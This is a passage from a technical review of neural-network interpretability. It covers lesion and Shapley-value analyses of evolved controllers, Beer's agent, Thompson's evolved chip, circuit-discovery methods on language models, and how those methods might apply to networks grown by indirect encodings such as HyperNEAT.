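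## Lesion and recording studies of evolved controllers

Researchers can find out which neurons a network depends on by removing some and testing it again, which neuroscientists call lesioning. They can also record each neuron's activity while the network performs its task. Most of the careful work of this kind uses directly encoded networks, so it helps to separate the effects of evolution from those of a growth rule.

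### Removing the neurons that appeared late

The most informative lesion test on grown networks is in *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development*, by Fehrman, Morra and Naumann. They used HyperNEAT, an indirect encoding, with a link expression output to wire a simulated animal whose brain grows. One brain layout, Fish, grows from 80 to 164 recurrent neurons, and the other, Ring, from 20 to 296. They fixed when and where each neuron appears, so evolution controlled only the compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) that sets the weights. The animal had to follow moving stripes or swim toward a light.

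Two of the five training conditions scored the animal at a single age, either the youngest or the oldest. The other three averaged its score over three, five or fifteen ages. Each condition had five runs for each of the four combinations of layout and task, for a total of 100 runs. Controllers trained at one age generally failed at other ages. Those trained at several ages performed much more consistently, including at ages outside their training.

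Fehrman and colleagues then removed every sensory and recurrent neuron that appears after the start of development, along with its connections. The remaining neurons still moved and changed speed with age as usual, and the CPPN stayed the same. At each age *T*, they calculated

$$\Delta F(T) = F_{\text{full}}(T) - F_{\text{restricted}}(T)$$

where *F* is the animal's score. A value near zero means little unless the animal performs well. Controllers trained only at the youngest age had values near zero later in development because they did badly with or without the extra neurons.

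Most controllers trained at several ages did better with the later neurons during at least part of development. But on the stripe task, in both layouts, the best controllers trained at fifteen ages performed well, and removing the later neurons reduced their performance only a little. This test removes 276 of the 296 recurrent neurons (93%) in the mature Ring brain and 84 of 164 in the mature Fish brain. The CPPN had connected those neurons to the rest of the network, and the Ring controller was densely connected throughout development, so an analyst working from the wiring diagram alone would probably have concluded that the later neurons contributed to the behaviour.

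The Fish result is stronger than the Ring result. The experimenters restricted which brain areas could connect, and their rules for Ring seem to give only one of the three areas a path to the motor neurons. If so, neurons in the other two areas could never have affected the animal's movement, and an analyst could have found this by tracing paths. In Fish, all three areas have a path to the motor neurons.

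HyperNEAT also extended its patterns to unused outputs in Clune's walking robots. In both cases, one function sets all the weights and the score doesn't penalise useless connections. But Fehrman and colleagues didn't compare HyperNEAT with a direct encoding, so their experiment can't show that HyperNEAT produces more unnecessary wiring.

The test also can't determine whether the later neurons were idle or doing the same job in parallel, because it shows only that the original neurons were nearly sufficient by themselves.

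### Why single lesions are not enough

Suppose a network works as long as at least one of two neurons is intact. Removing either neuron alone has no effect, so single lesions give each a contribution of 0, although removing both destroys the behaviour. Language models also have this kind of redundancy. ACDC, which deletes connections one after another, could remove whichever of two redundant connections it tested first and keep the other. The resulting circuit would work but would not show the redundancy.

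Eytan Ruppin's group developed methods for this problem and tested them on evolved agents that searched for food and navigated. Their controllers were fully recurrent networks, almost certainly with a direct encoding. Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin, in *Who Does What?*, lesioned many combinations of neurons and looked for a set of contributions that would predict the results. If *m*<sub>i</sub> is 1 when neuron *i* is intact and 0 when it is lesioned, the predicted performance is

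$$p(m) = f\left(\sum_i m_i c_i\right)$$

where *c*<sub>i</sub> is the contribution of neuron *i* and *f* is a function that never decreases. The algorithm starts with random contributions and fits *f* to the measured performance. It then holds *f* fixed while it adjusts the contributions to reduce the error, and repeats both steps until the error stops falling.

The researchers first tested their algorithm on a ten-neuron network they had designed, so they already knew which neurons mattered. Lesioning one neuron at a time missed three neurons that had backups. Correlating each neuron's activity with performance gave a high score to a neuron that had no effect. The algorithm identified the important neurons from 64 of the 1,024 possible combinations of lesions, and its predictions for 230 test combinations correlated at 0.998 with the measured performance.

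Predictions for three evolved controllers were about as good, with correlations above 0.99. In all three, the algorithm assigned a high contribution to a "command neuron" that earlier work had identified. Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin (1999), in *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents*, had found that such neurons switched the network between very different modes of behaviour. A command neuron emerged in every evolutionary run, although nobody had selected for one. The other neurons' roles varied. For example, only some controllers relied on feedback from their motor neurons to remember things.

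Aharonov-Barki and colleagues also measured how localised each task was. Their index is the standard deviation of the contributions divided by its maximum possible value, so it is 0 if all neurons contribute equally and 1 if a single neuron does everything. The three controllers scored 0.56, 0.35 and 0.47. To see what these values mean, suppose *k* of a network's *N* neurons share the work equally and the rest do nothing. The index is then

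$$L = \sqrt{\frac{N-k}{k(N-1)}}$$

In a ten-neuron network, the score is 0.67 if two neurons share the work equally, 0.51 if three do and 0.33 if five do. The two ten-neuron controllers scored 0.56 and 0.35, so their work was about as concentrated as if two or three neurons had shared it equally in the first and about five in the second. The third controller had just over 20 neurons, and its score corresponds to about four sharing the work equally.

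In *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003) also applied this approach to individual connections to find the main functional backbone of a controller. The approach predicted the effects of multiple lesions significantly better than single-lesion data did. They concluded that analyzing even simple neural systems requires multiple lesions.

Keinan and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, based their method on the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its members. Start with every neuron lesioned and restore them one at a time in some order. A neuron's Shapley value is the gain in performance when it is restored, averaged over all possible orders:

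$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* neurons, *S* is a set that doesn't include neuron *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the network's performance when only the neurons in *S* are intact.

In the two-neuron example, performance is 0 with no neurons and 1 with either one or both. The neuron restored first adds 1 and the other adds 0. Each neuron comes first in one of the two orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5.

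The Shapley value alone doesn't reveal that the neurons are redundant. If the network needed both neurons, restoring the first would add 0 and the second would add 1, which also averages to 0.5. To tell the two cases apart, an analyst has to measure the interaction as well. One measure takes the performance with both neurons, subtracts the performance with each one alone, and adds the performance with neither:

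| Measure | Either neuron is enough | Both neurons are needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single-lesion contribution of each neuron | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each neuron | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 |

The method of Keinan and colleagues measures interactions as well as contributions. Its main drawback is that an exact calculation requires measuring the network's performance under every combination of lesions. There are 1,024 combinations for ten neurons and about two billion for 31, the size of the *MorphoNAS* network. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* addressed this problem for evolved agents. Averaging over a random sample of orders gives an estimate without testing every combination.

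None of these calculations depends on how the genome encoded the network, so they would work on grown networks too. They could also settle the question about the late neurons in the Fish brain. An analyst could lesion the early neurons as a group, then the late neurons, then both together. Lesions identify only which parts matter, so explaining what those parts do takes other methods.

### Explaining a 14-neuron agent

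In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, Beer (2003) tried to explain an evolved network completely. The agent moves left and right beneath falling objects and must catch circles and avoid diamonds. Seven distance sensors feed five interneurons, which all connect to one another and drive two motor neurons. The encoding was direct, except that Beer imposed mirror symmetry, so one evolved number could set both a connection on the left and its counterpart on the right.

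The best agent averaged 97% on 10,000 random trials. It centres itself under the object and scans back and forth, then either stops under it or moves away. Beer found that it relies mainly on the object's width. A corner on the left or right side is enough to trigger avoidance, while the corner facing the agent makes very little difference.

To explain how the network does this, Beer held an object still at each point in the agent's field of view and calculated the velocity the agent would eventually settle into. The resulting map has regions where the agent moves toward the object, moves away from it or stops. A falling object passes through these regions faster than the neurons can settle, so the agent overshoots and has to turn back, which produces the scanning. A circle eventually reaches a central region where the agent stops. A diamond is wider, which enlarges the regions of avoidance,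 so the agent moves away before it can stop.

Beer traced the central region to particular connections. When the middle five sensors or all seven are active, inhibition outweighs excitation in the four interneurons that contribute most to the behavior. Beer tested two predictions from this explanation, and both were correct. The first was that the agent would catch diamonds in two ranges of width beyond the normal size. The second was that the agent would avoid a circle if the connection from interneuron 12 to interneuron 9 was briefly cut just as the circle entered the central region.

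The fifth interneuron, number 10, shows how a wiring diagram can mislead. It has a high threshold and inhibits itself, and most sensors either inhibit it or barely excite it, so Beer expected it to stay off most of the time. Removing it lowered the score for avoiding diamonds only from 99.4% to 99.2%, but lowered the score for catching circles from 95.1% to 88.8%, because the neuron has a small but crucial effect at one point in the behaviour. Beer considered the loss small enough to leave the neuron out of the rest of the analysis.

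Beer concluded that the distinction between circles and diamonds arises from the interaction between the network, its body and the falling object. Beer found no circle detector or corner detector, and no combination of interneurons that represented width. The network also had no clear moment of decision, since swapping a circle for a diamond partway through its fall could change the outcome until very late in the fall.

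Judged by its successful predictions, this explanation is better than most explanations of circuits. But circuit analysis looks for a small subgraph to isolate, and here nearly the whole network carries out the agent's fairly simple procedure. An analyst who treated the network as a function from inputs to outputs would also miss the scanning, because the agent's movements determine what it senses next. Clark, in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, called the work "a tour de force of detailed dynamical modeling". The analysis took a great deal of effort for a network of 14 neurons, and Beer had not yet checked whether other agents evolved for the task worked the same way.

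### How widely information is spread

Beer acknowledged that the agent might not need to represent the object because the object was always in view. Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami (2018), in *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence*, used a related task that required memory. Their agent had to catch small blocks and avoid large ones as they fell diagonally. It had four on/off sensors, with a blind spot in the middle, so it had to watch a block for several steps to learn its size and direction.

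They evolved three kinds of network for this task, each with about ten hidden neurons or memory states. In a recurrent neural network (RNN), every neuron can influence every other at the next step. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds separate controls over what to store and forget. A Markov Brain is a set of logic gates that read and write on/off states, and both the gates and their wiring evolve. The genome specifies every gate of a Markov Brain and every weight of an LSTM, so both encodings are direct. The RNN encoding was presumably direct too.

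The measure of representation comes from Marstaller, Hintze and Adami, in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (2012):

$$R = H(W : B \mid S)$$

This is the information, in bits, that the network's internal states *B* carry about the world *W* beyond what its sensors *S* currently provide. Hintze and colleagues calculated it separately for each neuron and each of three facts about the block: its size, its direction of travel, and whether it was to the left or right.

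They then measured how "smeared" the information was. For each neuron, they compared the amounts of information it carried about every pair of facts and added up the smaller amounts. A neuron with 0.2 bits about direction, 0.5 about location and 0.3 about size scores 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.7. A neuron that carries information about only one fact scores 0. For each fact, a similar sum over pairs of neurons measures how far it is spread across the network.

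Each type of network had 400 runs of 10,000 generations, and the comparison used only runs that reached perfect performance: 154 Markov Brains, 64 LSTMs and 130 RNNs. Markov Brains were the least smeared on both measures and RNNs the most. In Markov Brains, particular states became specialized early in evolution for storing direction, whereas in RNNs nearly all states stored some information about it. The less smeared types were also more robust to random sensor errors.

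All three types evolved for the same task with the same scoring, and probably with direct encodings, so a growth rule can't explain the difference. Hintze and colleagues suggest that the wiring causes it. A Markov Brain's connections can evolve freely, while the other two types have a fixed layout that connects nearly everything to everything else. If they are right, a grown network may also smear its information when its growth rule can't easily leave connections out. That would be a concern for HyperNEAT, whose networks used nearly every available connection on the retina problem. But this is a guess, because Hintze and colleagues didn't test grown networks.

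Other differences could also explain the result. Markov Brains have on/off states, while the other types have graded ones. The smearedness scores aren't adjusted for the total amount of information, so a network that stores more can score higher even if it spreads the information the same way.

Measuring one neuron at a time also has much the same weakness as lesioning one at a time. Suppose a block is large exactly when two neurons are in different states, and each neuron is on half the time for each size. The two neurons together specify the size exactly, but this measure would miss that because neither carries information about size alone. A neuron can also carry information that the network never uses, and only a lesion or a similar intervention would reveal whether the network uses it.

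### A chip that resisted analysis

Adrian Thompson's tone discriminator is a useful control case because it was very hard to explain even though its genome encoded the circuit directly, with no growth rule. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) evolved the settings of a reconfigurable chip to distinguish a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one. The genome was a string of 1,800 bits, 18 for each of the 100 logic cells in one corner of the chip.

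The task was difficult because the chip had no clock or other timing component. Each cell responded within a few nanoseconds, but the two tones repeated every tenth of a millisecond and every millisecond. Thompson tested each candidate on the physical chip instead of in simulation, and scored it only on the difference between its output voltages for the two tones. After 5,000 generations, the best circuit appeared to work perfectly.

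The circuit had many feedback loops and no modular layout. Thompson first removed everything that had no path to the output, which left about half the cells and wires. A program then tried fixing cells at constant values, one by one, and kept each change that didn't reduce performance. Some cells in one corner could each be fixed without a detectable difference, but fixing all of them did make a difference, so Thompson had to watch an oscilloscope for minutes at a time to decide which ones to keep.

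The circuit needed 32 of the 100 cells. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet fixing their values made the circuit perform worse. Fixing one of them severely damaged performance, although its output was not connected to anything. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. When he moved the design to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, so the circuit evidently depended on more than its wiring diagram showed.

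The chip shows that an evolved circuit can be very hard to read even when no growth rule produced it, but its strangest feature doesn't carry over to simulated networks, where neurons can affect each other only through the connections and other interactions that the program specifies. An analyst of a grown network may struggle to interpret its wiring diagram but can rely on it being complete.

It is also hard to say how much of the difficulty came from evolution. Thompson deliberately left out the constraints that engineers use to keep circuits understandable, such as a clock and limits on feedback. Another search method with the same freedom and the same score might have found an equally strange circuit. Size probably isn't the main reason for the difficulty, since the 32 cells aren't many more than the 20 or so neurons in the largest of Ruppin's three controllers.

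Researchers could explain much of how the evolved agents studied by Beer and by Ruppin's group worked, even though evolution had selected the agents only for performance, not legibility. This counts against blaming evolution alone for unreadable circuits. The encoding may still matter. Thompson wasn't surprised that the chip lacked modules, because nothing in its encoding favoured them, so a different encoding might have produced a more readable circuit.

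A fair test would apply the same lesions to networks evolved for the same task with direct and indirect encodings. Clune's walking robots would be good candidates because the HyperNEAT and FT-NEAT versions differed almost only in encoding. Multiple lesions would show whether the more regular HyperNEAT networks also relied on fewer neurons.

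## Tests of circuit methods on gradient-trained networks

Researchers developed most circuit methods on language models, where the methods work well on some behaviours and badly on others. These results are the baseline for judging the methods on grown networks. If a method fails on a grown network but would also have failed on a gradient-trained one, the growth rule did not cause the failure.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

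The simplest way to describe a network is neuron by neuron, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to things that seem unrelated. A well-known neuron in the image model InceptionV1, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three features if each feature has its own direction in the plane of the neurons' activity, with the directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative readings to zero recovers the correct strengths. If the first two features are both active with strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features come out at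 half strength.

Superposition therefore works best when features are rarely active at the same time. It also makes single neurons hard to read, because at least one of the two neurons must respond to several features. Most disagreement about circuit methods is over how common this is, and so whether an analyst should start from neurons, directions across neurons or the weights.

### Patching and automated search

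Activation patching overwrites chosen activations with values from a corrupted run. The analyst must first choose a behaviour, a set of inputs that produce it and a measure of how well the network performs. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced ACDC, describes a study in which the language model GPT-2 Small completed sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15". Any number above 17 is a sensible ending. A corrupted prompt could start the war in 1501, so almost any ending would be sensible. On this task, ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

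Patching every component separately is slow in a large model. Attribution patching estimates the effects from a gradient instead:

$$\Delta M \approx (\tilde h - h) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial h}$$

Here *h* is a component's normal activation, *h̃* is its activation in the corrupted run, and *M* is the performance measure. One backward pass gives the gradients for all components. According to *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), later work showed that this approximation can outperform automated search with exact patching.

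Circuit search has also become more reusable. *MechRL* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an agent that removes connections from a model's graph. Without further training, the agent found faithful circuits for twelve behaviours and also worked on behaviours it had not seen. But most circuit searches are still heuristic, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that they come without guarantees and that even a small perturbation can make a circuit stop matching the full model.

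Some of the circuits are very small. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) used ten million prompts to look for groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that repeatedly influenced the same predictions. After "an", one group of six neurons across six layers promotes words that start with a vowel. Removing these six changed the model's predictions after "an" by a median KL divergence of 4.99, where zero means the predictions are identical. The researchers also tried keeping these six and removing all the other neurons in those layers' MLP blocks (the parts of a transformer that process each position separately), except four that are always active. The median divergence was then only 0.053.

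Each of those MLP blocks has 14,336 neurons, so ten neurons were enough to replace about 86,000 on this task. The attention heads and the other layers stayed intact, so the ten neurons are not the whole mechanism. The behaviour is also among the simplest in grammar. Still, the result is good evidence that a large trained network can have small parts with identifiable functions. The search grouped neurons by their joint importance rather than by how densely they connect to each other, so it could in principle find functional groups in a grown network with a low *Q*.

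### When several circuits fit

Finding a circuit that works doesn't show that it is the only one. Méloux and colleagues tested this on networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One of them computed XOR with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. Its 18 connections form at most 262,144 subsets.

They first looked for subnetworks that computed XOR by themselves. They measured each circuit's error, the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network disagree, and found many different circuits with an error of zero. For a given circuit, several assignments of logic gates to its neurons were consistent with the neurons' activity. They then took two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons whose states tracked each algorithm's variables. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and each matched more than one set of neurons.

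These explanations are incompatible because they posit different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different neurons. The tiny task probably makes the problem worse. XOR has only four inputs, and only 16 Boolean functions of two inputs exist, so matching the right one is not very demanding. A circuit for the retina problem would have to match the network on 256 inputs. Still, the result shows that passing the usual tests is weaker evidence than it looks. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an analyst could settle for an explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it, even if other explanations would do the same.

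Redundancy causes a related problem. GPT-2 Small can complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that some attention heads copy the right name to the output, and that other heads take over when these are disabled. Disabling the main heads therefore has less effect than their normal contribution would suggest.

Models also seem to process facts through several routes. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a language model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so an analyst could still read the knowledge even though it was distributed.

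### Learned dictionaries and attribution graphs

If superposition is common, the analyst needs to recover features from the neurons that share them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) attempts this for one layer. The analyst records the layer's activations *h* on a large number of inputs, then trains a second network to compress and rebuild them:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + c$$

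The list *z* is much longer than *h*, but TopK sets all except its *k* largest entries to zero. Each entry of *z*, called a latent, ideally corresponds to one feature. The analyst interprets a latent by looking at the inputs that activate it most, or has a language model write a description and tests how well it predicts the latent's activity.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked these scores in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the layer had dimensions, with 32 active at a time. To score a description of a latent, they had another language model use it to judge whether the highlighted words in a text were the ones that activated the latent.

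In many settings the random models scored about as well as the trained ones. Small random models scored worse than small trained ones, but the gap narrowed in larger models. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each word's usual input vector, and the scores fell close to chance.

A random transformer has learned nothing about language, so its high score can't reflect learned computation. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract features, while in random models they mostly responded to one or a few words. This suggests that the SAEs on random models accurately captured something trivial, the identity of the input word. The finding undermines the description score more than SAEs themselves, and it doesn't apply to circuits that researchers have tested by intervention on a real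 behaviour. But Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of random networks, and they recommend testing every explanation against explicit alternatives.

SAEs also lose information. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that replacing one layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction usually worsens a language model's text predictions to about the level of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Later SAEs may do better, but a circuit made of latents needs SAEs at several layers, so their errors can add up.

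Attribution graphs use a different kind of dictionary, called a transcoder, which learns to imitate what an MLP block does to its input instead of rebuilding the activations at one point. The method goes roughly like this:

1. Train transcoders to stand in for the model's MLP blocks.
2. Run one prompt, keep the attention patterns from the original model, and add a correction for whatever the transcoders get wrong.
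3. Calculate how strongly each active feature affects later features and the output.
4. Remove the features and links that contribute little.
5. Turn some of the remaining features up or down in the original model and check that the output changes as the graph predicts.

Such a graph might contain one feature that detects "Michael Jordan" and another that detects sport, which together activate a feature for discussion of basketball (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*).

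A graph of this kind explains one prompt at a time, and its features belong to the transcoder, so step 5 is essential. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many transcoder features closely match single neurons. For these features, the matching neuron's activity predicted when the feature was active, with a median score of at least 0.977, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

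### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead of the activations. In its recent form, it writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of rank one:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each piece reads one direction from the layer's input and writes one direction to its output. Training adjusts the pieces so that, on any given input, the network needs only a few of them and its output barely changes when the others are removed at random. The pieces a behaviour needs then serve as its circuit. The method, the newest of these, requires gradients and a large range of inputs, but no ready-made units such as attention heads or MLP blocks. Bushnaq and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, published *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* in June 2025 and had extended the work to language models by May 2026, in *Interpreting Language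 Model Parameters*.

### The case that neurons are already readable

These methods may be less necessary than researchers thought. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its main evidence for superposition. Cammarata's opinion carries some weight because Cammarata helped to find the original example, in which a car feature in InceptionV1 seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. On a second look, nothing later in the network used that combination of neurons, so the network wasn't storing the car feature there.

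Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were interpretable. Cammarata attributes this to problems with the architecture, and reports that ordinary improvements to it made 99–100% of the layer's neurons easy to interpret, without changing the model's size or training data. Versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Neurons in the smaller versions represented coarser concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than several unrelated concepts.

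Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. (A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation.) About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Jobs that seem unrelated often have a shared history. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

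Cammarata acknowledges that these percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation the analyst will still examine, and calls the essay a working hypothesis. The news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) quotes criticism from Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considered the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

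In a companion paper in November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each word through a few of its many "experts", which are separate groups of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the selected experts raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Using a neuron's description, another model could judge with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier than telling apart two passages on similar subjects. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.

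The sparsity result comes from one model, so inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, ran a similar test on 23. This measured how many neurons each model has to keep for each word if its error may rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Model family | Sizes | Neurons needed per word | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
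| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Tigges and colleagues reported that, under their rule, the model they tested kept 7.8% of the active neurons in its selected experts. This figure also makes the result look more favourable than it was, because it excludes an expert that processes every word, which they had left intact. Counting that expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons.

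Preserving everything the model predicts about a word takes 286,000 neurons, which is too many for anyone to follow at once. A circuit for one behaviour can be far smaller, as the ten neurons for "an" show. The two sides are partly measuring different things. Most neurons may well have a function that a person can describe, while the whole computation involves too many of them for a complete account. Shone and Dunlap's results support the first point. They found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

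### Training networks to have small circuits

Researchers can also change the network instead of the method. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They describe the resulting circuits as more understandable than any before. At a given size, sparser models are easier to read but perform worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than current language models have.

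*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) added sparsity to the attention layers of already trained transformers, then counted the components needed to explain 90% of a prediction. The sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer attention heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections between components.

In an earlier experiment, brain-inspired modular training gave each neuron a position and penalised long connections during gradient descent, which makes it the closest match to the connection cost from the evolution literature. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that it made automated circuit discovery faster and the circuits better. So legibility depends a good deal on whether training rewards it, in both gradient-trained and evolved networks. However, the connection cost improved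 performance on the retina problem, whereas sparsity makes transformers worse. This may be because the retina problem splits into two halves, and predicting text probably doesn't split so neatly.

### Where each method would break on a grown network

Barez and colleagues list transferring methods beyond transformers as an open problem in mechanistic interpretability. Predictions about how well these methods would work on grown networks are therefore inferences from what each method requires.

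Patching needs pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. These are easy to make for the retina problem, because an analyst can change the left half of the image and leave the right half alone. ACDC's weak point is that it deletes connections one at a time. Suppose 20 connections carry the same signal into a neuron, and losing any one of them lowers performance by 5%. ACDC would delete all 20 in turn and destroy the behaviour if its threshold were 6%, and would keep all 20 if it were 4%, so no threshold would give a smaller circuit that works. HyperNEAT seems likely to produce such wiring, since one smooth function sets every weight and its retina networks used nearly all their connections. Patching connections in groups would help.

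Attribution patching has a different weakness: it relies on a straight-line approximation. If a Gaussian neuron's input moves from 0 to 1, its output falls from 1 to 0.37, but the slope at 0 is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero. Sigmoid neurons that are fully on or off cause similar errors. The neurons in a HyperNEAT network usually share one activation function, so mixed functions are more of a problem for CPPNs. These errors hardly matter on small networks, where exact patching takes little compute.

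Feedback loops complicate circuit analysis but don't prevent it. Unrolling the *MorphoNAS* network over 100 time steps turns its 87 connections into 8,700, which a computer can still search quickly. Controllers are harder to analyze because their outputs affect their later inputs. Patching a robot's network changes how the robot moves and what its sensors detect, so activations saved from the corrupted run no longer match its situation. Beer avoided this problem by briefly cutting one connection at a chosen moment and predicting what the agent would do next.

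Recurrent networks can also have readable parts. Barez and colleagues mention work from the 1990s that turned recurrent networks into finite-state automata, machines with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. They also mention researchers who found single neurons in these networks that tracked quotation marks or brackets.

SAEs look like a poor fit for small grown networks. Clune's retina network had eight neurons in its first hidden layer. An SAE with the proportions Heap and colleagues used would have 512 latents for that layer, but the task has only 256 possible inputs. The SAE could reconstruct the activations perfectly by giving every input its own latent, without explaining them. A controller that runs for thousands of steps would supply more data, but the analyst might still not need an SAE. If a short formula produces low-rank weights, the layer carries fewer quantities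 than it has neurons, which is the opposite of superposition. Principal component analysis would often be enough to find those quantities.

Attribution graphs are hard to build for networks grown from compact rules because the first step is training a transcoder to imitate a block of the network. Networks from neural developmental programs have no fixed layers, so they offer no obvious block to imitate. Clune's walking robots did have a hidden layer of 20 neurons, but a transcoder with 64 features per neuron would replace it with 1,280 features, making the explanation larger than the layer itself.

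Parameter decomposition may suit grown networks best. In the eight-neuron example where sixteen connections carry a single sum, a method that looks for rank-one pieces should find the sum directly. It would work less well when the weights are a Gaussian function of distance, because it would return several pieces and could fail to show that every output applies the same template.

Repetition would also create more valid circuits. If a growth rule makes eight identical neurons and any four are enough, there are 70 valid ways to choose the four. This is less alarming than what Méloux and colleagues found, because all 70 circuits do the same thing in the same way, and an analyst who noticed the symmetry would count them as one.

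The random-transformer result suggests a control for grown networks too. Much of the regularity in HyperNEAT's wiring seems to come from the encoding, so an explanation based on that regularity should also be tested on a network grown from a random rule. Shuffling a network's weights would be too weak a control, because it would remove the regularity as well as the function.

### Attempts on generated networks

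No published study appears to have run activation patching, ACDC, SAEs, attribution graphs or parameter decomposition on a network grown by HyperNEAT or a neural developmental program. One may exist under another name, since people who evolve networks tend to call this kind of work lesion analysis. Claims that circuit analysis works or fails on grown networks are extrapolation until such a study tests them directly.

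The nearest attempt, *Generating Interpretable Networks using Hypernetworks* (2023), used a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. The paper treats the hypernetwork as a way to compress weights, on the theory that networks with simpler descriptions are easier to interpret. A setting controls how strongly training favours simplicity. The hypernetwork generated networks that used three different algorithms to sum the absolute values of their inputs. The researchers had expected only one, but they could make sense of all three afterwards.

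That is a counterexample to the idea that generated wiring has to be unreadable, but the conditions were favourable. The task was simple, gradient descent trained the hypernetwork, and the training directly rewarded short descriptions. HyperNEAT's CPPNs are usually small, but their score normally depends only on the grown network's behaviour.

Researchers have also examined the internals of neural cellular automata, the grids of cells that *HyperNCA* used to grow weights. In this later work the automaton does the task itself, so it is closer to an ordinary recurrent network than to a growth rule. *Neural Cellular Automata Learn General Features in their Hidden Channels* (2026) studied automata with about 9,800 parameters that classify handwritten digits. Each cell holds several numbers, called channels, and the study probed the hidden channels to find out how the automata store and process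 information about the digits.

*MetaLearnNCA* (2026) is a little closer to growth, because one automaton writes a fixed "program" onto a grid and a second uses it to classify the image. Pictures of the program's channels suggested that some had specialised, for instance in matching the general shape of a digit or attending to one spot. The second automaton's channels looked chaotic. The researchers suggest these may represent some higher-order feature of the task, but pictures alone aren't enough to confirm this. They also damaged regions of the program and measured accuracy, which tests robustness to damage at different places on the grid. To find out what the chaotic channels do, they would need to lesion or patch the channels themselves.

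## Studies that read the growth rule instead of the wiring

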